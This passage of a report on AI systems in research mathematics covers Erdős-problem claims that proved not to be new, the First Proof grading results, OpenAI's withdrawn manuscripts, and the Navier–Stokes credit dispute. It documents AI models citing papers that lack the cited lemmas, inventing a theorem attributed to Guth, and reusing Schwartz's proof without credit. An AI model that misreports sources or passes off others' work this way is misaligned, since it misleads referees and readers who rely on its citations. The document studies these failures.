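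They were excited to have an exact answer, partly because GPT-5 had proved half of it. They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the proof matched his exactly. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's argument without recognizing the source. When asked in a fresh session what it knew about the question, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

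In October, people left the references GPT-5 had supplied out of their announcement. In this case GPT-5 omitted the reference, and two experts had no way to tell from the proof that it was Alon's. A Lean version of the proof would have passed every check without revealing its source.

### A $1,000 conjecture disproved twice

The disproof of problem 707 is the clearest case of a correct result that wasn't new. Boris Alexeev, who later ran Aristotle on problem 124, produced it with Dustin Mixon of Ohio State University.

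A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. In {1, 2, 4}, for example, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. A perfect difference set uses clock arithmetic with v hours, and every nonzero hour must occur exactly once as a difference. The set {1, 2, 4} has this property on a seven-hour clock, because subtracting in both directions gives each number from 1 to 6 once.

Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be enlarged to a perfect difference set modulo some positive integer, and he offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) found the conjecture in at least 16 of his papers, published between 1976 and 1997.

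Their counterexample is {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. Suppose that a perfect difference set B contains these five numbers. The number of hours must be v = q² + q + 1 for some whole number q. The proof uses older results about the numbers x whose double, 2x, is in B:

- If q is odd, no shifted copy of B contains more than two such numbers. (Shifting means adding the same number to every element. B itself counts as a copy, shifted by 0.)
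- If q is even, these numbers make up exactly one shifted copy of B.

B contains 1, 2 and 4, and also their doubles 2, 4 and 8. Since three numbers in B have doubles in B, q can't be odd. If q is even, the numbers whose doubles are in B form a single shifted copy of B. Two different copies have only one number in common, so this copy, which contains 1, 2 and 4, must be B itself. The double of every number in B is therefore in B. Since 8 is in B, so is 16. But then 16 − 13 = 4 − 1, so a difference occurs twice.

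While preparing their paper, Alexeev and Mixon looked for work on a related conjecture and found a 1947 article by Marshall Hall. In one sentence after a theorem, Hall gives −8, −6, 0, 1, 4 as a set that cannot be enlarged in this way. He had published a counterexample 29 years before Erdős first posed the problem.

The two were so surprised that they suspected an error in Hall's proof. They didn't know Lean, so they had ChatGPT write a formal proof of both counterexamples. The proof took about a week and ran to more than 6,000 lines, and Lean accepted both counterexamples. They also had to repair the existing formal statement of the conjecture, which accidentally allowed a clock with zero hours.

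A hand calculation also confirms Hall's example. If B contains his five numbers, it contains the doubles of −4, −3, 0 and 2. The copy of B shifted by −4 contains −4, −3 and 0, so q can't be odd. If q is even, that copy must also contain 2, so 6 is in B. But 6 − 0 = 0 − (−6), so a difference occurs twice. A later paper, *Formalizing Singer Sidon Constructions and Sidon Set Infrastructure in Lean 4* (2026), also describes Alexeev and Mixon's work as a rediscovery of Hall's counterexample.

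Lean confirmed that Hall had been right, but the two men learned only by accident that he had been first. Others had come close to noticing this. Richard Guy's well-known book of unsolved problems cites Hall's article two sentences before it states Erdős's conjecture.

Alexeev and Mixon report that no language model could find Hall's result either, even when they told it that such a result existed. They suspect that a paywall was the reason. They found a match when they searched Google for a passage from the article's first page, but not when they searched for text from later pages. The remark that led them to the article happened to be on the first page.

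### Tao's tracker

After the October episode, mathematicians needed a public record of which AI results were new. Terence Tao set up a wiki that sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by how much people helped and whether earlier work existed. The page is no longer updated, and its last data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, counts the entries:

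| Category | What it covers | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 |
| Literature search | AI helped to look for earlier work | 77 |
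| Formalization | Translation of a result or proof into a formal language | 184 |
| Rewriting | Help with the exposition | 9 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 |

Adding up the rows doesn't give the number of solved problems, because one problem can appear in several categories and some entries are partial, incorrect or unverified results.

The first two rows give some idea of how often a result that seems original turns out to have a precedent. They contain 86 records, and some problems have more than one. For 25 of these records, or 29%, someone later found comparable work. Unless new records are added, this share can only rise as people find more old papers.

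Much of the early progress came from searching the literature. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly this way. The wiki's final count of 77 literature-search problems includes some where the search found only partial or related results.

Tao also warned against reading too much into the entries. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he says the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A problem open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt.

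The following winter, two problems thought to be newly solved turned out to have known solutions. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a solution by Erdős himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully. The other was problem 397, which, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), had been a question in the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

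### Results that have held up

Barreto and Price solved problem 728 ten days after their Christmas claim, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. In May 2026 they published a more significant result, on problem 1196, with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Several of the co-authors were experts likely to recognize earlier work.

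The case for novelty is strongest when many experts have tried a problem and know one another's partial results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists three such problems that AI systems have solved: 90, 146 and 183. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI announced a counterexample in May 2026. Bloom, who had rejected claims by OpenAI seven months earlier, calls the three solutions a "watershed moment".

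He is less impressed by many of the others. He writes that the problems were often obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. These results can still be new in the sense that nobody had published them.

Novelty comes in degrees. A model can copy a published proof, adapt one, combine several known methods, or contribute an idea that nobody had before. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and that a small change everyone had missed can solve even a famous problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result raised the related question of who deserves credit when several people are working on similar ideas.

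### Why no program can certify novelty

A single earlier paper is enough to show that a result is old, but showing that it is new would require ruling out every book, article, thesis and competition paper that might contain it, in any language and under any name. Lean has no equivalent of a proof term for novelty. Searching Mathlib wouldn't establish novelty either, because most published mathematics has never been formalized.

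AI systems have at least made searching much easier. Bloom and Tao began to note on the website when GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate". The name is a good one because the report is evidence of novelty, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the model can search.

Suppose that half of the listed problems an AI system solves have a forgotten solution in print, and that a search finds such a solution 80% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that a solution is already in print falls from 50% to about 17%. A second, independent failure would reduce it to about 4%. But searches by different models aren't independent if the same paywall blocks them all. Every search failed for problem 707, although its solution had been in print for 78 years.

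Literature search also makes the list a better test of original work, because each forgotten solution it finds removes a problem that had already been solved. Bloom had a similar aim when he started the website, hoping to clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would show the limits of current knowledge.

The training that helps a model recognize old results also gives it more to repeat without attribution. Disconnecting a model from the internet prevents it from looking up a proof during the attempt, but can't remove one it learned in training. Researchers could ask the model where an idea came from, but Guruswami and Gopalan's experience suggests that it may be unable to identify the source.

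### Successes without the failures

Even if every result on a list is correct and new, the list can give a false picture of what AI systems can do. Tao observes that a person or company whose tool makes no progress on a problem has little reason to say so, and that reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he adds that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help.

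Human help can make a large difference to whether a model finds a proof. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Someone who saw only their successful proofs would not know how much had depended on the prompt.

Records that include failures look much less impressive. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a public database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that only one or two percent succeeded. Reviewers on the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, can label an attempt "known" if it reproduces an old result, or "technicality" if it solves the problem as worded but not as intended.

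A team led by Google DeepMind had Gemini examine 700 conjectures that a website listed as open, and settled 13. *From Solvers to Research* reports that five of the solutions were apparently new and eight were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine reports four and nine, possibly because someone found an earlier solution to one of the five. By either count, most of the 13 solutions were not new. An announcement of "13 open problems settled" would have been accurate by the website's definition of "open" but would have misled nearly all readers.

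OpenAI's October 2026 collection is harder to interpret. The company posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 groups of related results. The ratio is about 9%, but *From Solvers to Research* cautions against reading this as a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the results before publishing them.

The remedy is to choose the problems in advance and report every outcome. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026. The research organization Epoch AI gave each of five AI systems one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) and the other four systems solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's collection. That count includes solutions from anyone, with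 any budget and any number of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the 3%.

Epoch AI argues that the models it tested can't have learned these solutions in training, because no proof was known when it chose the problems. This is probably true of nearly all the problems, given how much attention they have had. But mathematicians would have said the same of problem 707, which had a $1,000 prize and appeared in at least 16 papers.

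First Proof, another test, avoids this weakness by using problems that are already solved. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research, together with proofs they have never posted online. Tao reports that in the second round, expert referees accepted at least one AI solution for each of seven of the ten problems, with minor revisions at most. The organizers can be fairly sure that no model had seen the contributors' proofs, but someone else might have published a proof, so the referees also had to judge novelty and check the citations.

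## AI proofs released without a formal check

First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, provides the best evidence of how often these systems get informal proofs wrong. Its referees had no Lean code to rely on, so they had to judge each proof by reading it.

### The first round

In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions that had come up in its authors' own research. The authors posted encrypted answers online and gave everyone a week to try the questions. They didn't grade the attempts or verify how much human help the AI systems had received. The only verdicts came from an informal online discussion among mathematicians.

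OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the participating AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but the organizers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by Kolda, one of the organizers, quotes a journalist's report that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The rules did not allow this. The figure of six is therefore not any one system's success rate, and it leaves out the wrong proofs people submitted.

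### The second round

For the second round, in late May and June, the organizers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a known human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several AI models and dropped two that turned out to follow quickly from published results. None of these models solved any of the final ten.

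Four systems then had 24 hours to solve the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams built the other three, which were harnesses, or programs that call publicly available models many times. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and each answer had two or three referees. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees asked for major revisions if an answer had a mathematical gap and they would want to review the correction, and they rejected it if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

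| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed (44%), and these covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine answers because OpenAI's service failed during one problem. Technical faults corrupted part of Momus's run, and the pass rate without Momus is 55%.

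Someone who receives a single AI-written proof needs to know how likely it is to be right. The 39 separate verdicts are more useful for this than the best system's score, which press reports concentrated on. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives that score as six out of ten, and *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as six or seven.

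At least five of the rejected answers included a statement that the proof was incomplete. Half of the remaining 34 answers passed, so experts can't assume that a complete-looking proof from a leading model is correct. The 50% failure rate doesn't apply to AI proofs in general, because the contributors had chosen problems that other models couldn't solve, and newer systems are stronger.

A weaker source, the anonymous slide set *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), reports that reviewers audited 137 flawed papers to find 13 correct solutions, apparently in Gemini's work on 700 Erdős problems. The slides misreport the results of First Proof's second round, so this number needs checking too.

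### How an error hides in a fluent proof

The referees noticed that the systems often worked out the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, either appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result.

Problem 3 is a good example. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability p, so the total weight switched on averages p. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

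With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are on. The chance of this is 3p² − 2p³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails. Examples with two or three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it up to 1/3 might be as hard as settling the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians have only partly resolved in almost 40 years.

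ChatGPT produced a purported proof for the whole range up to 1/3. The proof reduced the problem to two lemmas and cited published papers for both. The reduction was straightforward and apparently correct, but the papers don't contain the lemmas. The whole difficulty of the problem lies in the first lemma, which compares unequal weights with equal ones. Even a slightly weaker version of that lemma is an open conjecture.

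For Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such statement. A referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the rest, because the conclusion followed from the invented theorem.

The error in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 was harder to find. The problem is to determine whether a system described by an equation driven by random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT's argument relied on a property holding from every starting state, but the theorem ChatGPT cited guarantees it only from almost every starting state. A second equilibrium could exist entirely among the exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating this error.

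In Lean, the missing lemmas would have shown up as a `sorry` or an extra axiom. Lean also rejects a proof that uses a theorem about almost every state where it needs one about every state.

Correct answers could also be hard to read. One referee rated the UCLA system's solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless but found its technical steps so interleaved and unmotivated that it was quite difficult to check line by line. ChatGPT solved the same problem with the same general strategy as the human authors, but another referee described its proof as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Referees normally use a proof's main ideas to judge which steps need the most attention, so a correct proof without them takes longer to check.

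### Why refereeing doesn't scale

First Proof's 30 referees met at Harvard for two days. If they all worked the whole time, they spent 60 person-days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half on each. At that rate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 person-days, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

The real figure would probably be higher, because First Proof's answers were at most 12 pages long and each problem already had a human proof. Nobody is an expert in all the fields that OpenAI's manuscripts cover, so the work would fall to many small groups of specialists who have their own research to do.

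Repairing a proof can take longer than finding the fault. A referee of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 thought the approach was right but that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the proof. For Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees spent a long time looking for a proof of it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to establish.

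### What AI reviewers add

If people can't read everything, AI systems could do some of the refereeing. First Proof allows a rough comparison because ProofCouncil and the UCLA system mainly used the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but with far more computing per problem, some of it for checking citations.

ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT alone, but it passed only one more problem and cost 27 times as much. Its answer to Problem 5 was flawless, and its answer to Problem 4 stated clearly that the main result was not proved, whereas ChatGPT had invented a theorem. The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed the same five problems.

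The extra checking did not prevent bad citations. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 24 of the 39 answers. The UCLA system based its answer to Problem 3 on a comparison lemma much like ChatGPT's and attributed the lemma to papers that don't contain it. The referees found a counterexample to this lemma. Two systems built on the same model made nearly the same mistake, so a reviewer built on that model might well accept it.

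AI reviewers are more useful when they return something a person can check. Kevin Buzzard describes such a case in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He needed an account of a standard theory in algebra and had two AI models write one in prose. He read it and then gave it to the company Logos, whose AI tool found a false claim he had missed. The tool supplied an explicit counterexample, which Buzzard could verify himself without trusting the tool. A report of no errors would have been much weaker evidence, because he couldn't have known how thorough the check was.

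### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reports that the company's model formalized all ten arguments in Lean. The October release was far larger but included formalizations for only about 42% of the main results.

Even that percentage overstates how many main theorems were checked, because some of the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's figures imply that roughly 470 of the 722 manuscripts, or 65%, had no formal check of their main theorems. If one in twenty of these theorems were false, the collection would contain more than 20 false ones, and readers would not know which.

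Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers and warned that unformalized results might contain errors.

OpenAI had to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but it can make two terms add up when they should cancel. Alex Townsend of Cornell University, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), was not surprised that the error had spread to several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced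 the Lean-verified results first.

OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, with changes that included repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found the error in the withdrawn manuscripts, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. If an internal audit did find it, OpenAI could presumably have waited a day and published after the audit.

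### What the corrections show

The first day's corrections affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This rate isn't comparable to the 56% of answers that did not pass in First Proof, because OpenAI used a stronger model and chose which results to publish. First Proof's referees also read every answer, whereas most of OpenAI's manuscripts have probably had few careful readers, so some errors may not have been found yet.

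OpenAI keeps a public log of withdrawals and revisions alongside the manuscripts. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and a formalized share of 42%. It also cited a report in The Conversation that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions.

The press reports don't separate corrections to formalized results from corrections to unformalized ones, so they can't show how much Lean reduced the error rate. A Lean proof of the intended theorem can't contain a sign error like the one in October, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no such proof. Some of the fourteen revised manuscripts may have had one, since Lean doesn't check citations or explanations.

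The prose published with a Lean proof can give a different argument from the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal check covers only the one written in Lean.

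### Claims confirmed, disputed and unread

Mathematicians have had little time to judge the most prominent results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* names three, none of which outside mathematicians had confirmed when it was published in October:

- A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for a computer to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.
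- A solution to the free group factor problem, a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.
- A proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

The third statement is now known to be true, because it follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge's Lean proof established in November. But OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

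Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and that only one of the 30 was formally verified. He expected acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland, who later ran the checks on Alpöge's proof, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

The quality of the writing also affects how soon anyone reads the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A paper like that could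 go unread for years without anyone finding a mistake in it.

Experts have openly disputed one later claim. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month while they checked it.

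In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected to the announcement when the committee released the Lean code. The official description of the prize problem excludes what it calls weak existence unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but may establish very little about that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof establishes only weak existence and so does not solve that part of the problem. He doesn't claim to have found an invalid step in the Lean code.

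In a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit notes that the committee, in assessing the main result, mostly checked whether the Lean code matches the claims in the prose. He considers this too narrow. Woit is a fierce critic of publicity in physics, and his posts are polemical, but anyone can compare the theorem with the wording of the prize problem.

### Refusing to read, and what readers find

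Some mathematicians no longer want to read an AI-written proof until a computer has checked it. In July 2026, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written answer to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. In a group with four elements, multiplying four copies of any element together gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the corresponding rule always holds for group schemes, a generalization of groups used in algebraic geometry. An OpenAI model had found a counterexample of order 4.

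Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a formalization. Four hours later his colleague had one, 1,076 lines of Lean written by another AI model. Buzzard says his check took under five minutes. He confirmed that the code compiled, that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, and that it claimed what it should. Reading 12 pages closely would have taken far longer and left him less certain.

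His policy is harder to follow when Mathlib lacks the necessary theory. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, announced in May, depended on a theorem in number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. The company Logical Intelligence formalized the paper within a week, but only by assuming that theorem. A month later, Boris Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced a complete formalization of 1.2 million lines, which an AI model had produced in three weeks.

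The case for expert reading is that experts notice things a formal check would miss. First Proof's referees recognized that ProofCouncil had solved Problem 5 by a new route and had proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. They also saw that its partial answer to Problem 3 solved a new family of cases but left out a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture that would have given a stronger result.

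They also found copying. Problem 2 was a variant of a result that Richard Schwartz published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing him. Such a paper from a human author would probably have been rejected immediately.

Formalizing a proof before experts read it would combine Buzzard's approach with expert reading. A formal check would have stopped the false proofs of Problems 3, 4 and 5 before they reached a referee, leaving the experts more time to judge ideas and credit. When formalization takes four hours of computing, the people who publish a proof have little excuse for leaving it to their readers. Developers of AI systems are also much better placed to do it than most mathematicians. For results that depend on large amounts of theory not yet formalized, expert reading may remain the only practical check for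 some time.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September led mathematicians to form the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel. On 29 September, a week before the large release, the group recommended that AI companies disclose the model, prompts and computing they used and the number of attempts they made. OpenAI consulted the group about the release, but according to International Business Times Australia, the group has not endorsed the findings.

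The release met these recommendations only in part:

| Recommended disclosure | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Model | A description of it as an unreleased frontier model, without a name |
| Prompts | None |
| Computing | Estimates, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time per result |
| Attempts | A total of about 4,000 problems |

OpenAI also published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received. They also can't repeat the work, because they don't have access to the model.

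OpenAI disclosed the total number of problems, which was an improvement on August. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not indicated then how many problems it had tried without success. But the average computing time covers only the published results. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used about 32 hours of computing time for each of the 372 groups of related results that OpenAI published.

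Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, as open science requires. Other mathematicians could then test whether the model's successes were concentrated in easier areas and see where the questions came from. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

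## What mathematicians want beyond correctness

In early September 2026 Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a few days later OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Lean accepted both, and few mathematicians doubted either. The Navier–Stokes proof still caused an uproar, with mathematicians arguing over who deserved the credit and whether OpenAI had answered the interesting version of the question. Those who tried to learn something from the paper mostly failed.

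### Four versions of one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations come from applying Newton's second law to a fluid as if it were a continuous substance, with no molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up friction within the fluid (νΔu), differences in pressure (−∇p) and any external force (f), such as gravity. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, rules out compression.

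Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lets a solver prove any one of four statements:

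| Statement | Space | External force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeats periodically | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | Repeats periodically | Smooth | The same as C |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

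Only C and D permit a force, so C is not the opposite of A. Both could be true.

Producing a blowup is easy if the force can be anything. One can pick an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, pick any pressure, put both into the equation and solve for the force f. But that force usually becomes infinite too. The hard part is designing a flow in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

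### Eighty-eight hours

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years on this approach while most specialists relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build a flow from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. Together the layers produce a singularity, but their combined force can become rough. By 2023 they had produced a singularity with a rough force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

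Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann Hypothesis proof, took the next step by proving blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had help from several AI models, and by 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean. They planned to write it up properly before announcing it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open problems and gave the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents also tried an easier question, the Euler equations with no force, and found a blowup in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed useful findings between groups.

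The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified the proof in Lean in another 17 hours. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the proof, or 800 hours for each of the paper's 166 pages.

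The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts their cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct.

### Who deserves the credit

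Buckmaster and Alpöge published just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) lists three results with Lean proofs, covering the Euler equations and two related models of fluids. Buckmaster said that rumours had forced them to publish early. He apologised for the writing and said that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

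Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of turning to the problem only after hearing about his work, and of twice asking him to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor. Alpöge had taken part in a personal capacity. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck apologised for one remark. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority because it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too.

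The most serious question concerns private drafts. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout the project. OpenAI trains its models on user interactions. Buckmaster asked the company about this and says he got no answer.

OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that no one accessed specific user data. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Bubeck is more categorical in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026): "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

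Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the one the pair had used. This is weak evidence of a leak, because both groups could have built on the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew more than they let on. No public evidence settles the question, and the Lean code doesn't record where the ideas came from.

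OpenAI says the rumours helped it. A company that hears a problem is within reach knows where to spend millions of dollars on computing, even if it never sees a draft. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, doubts that OpenAI would have spent as much on a problem where people had made no recent progress.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the wider issue is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. OpenAI's hedged statement about de-identified data suggests researchers can't be sure. Mathematicians who type an unpublished idea into such a tool may be helping to train a model that later competes with them.

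The older work is less disputed. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with their result on the Euler equations with a force, while its own result is for the Euler equations without a force.

### The official problem and the one specialists study

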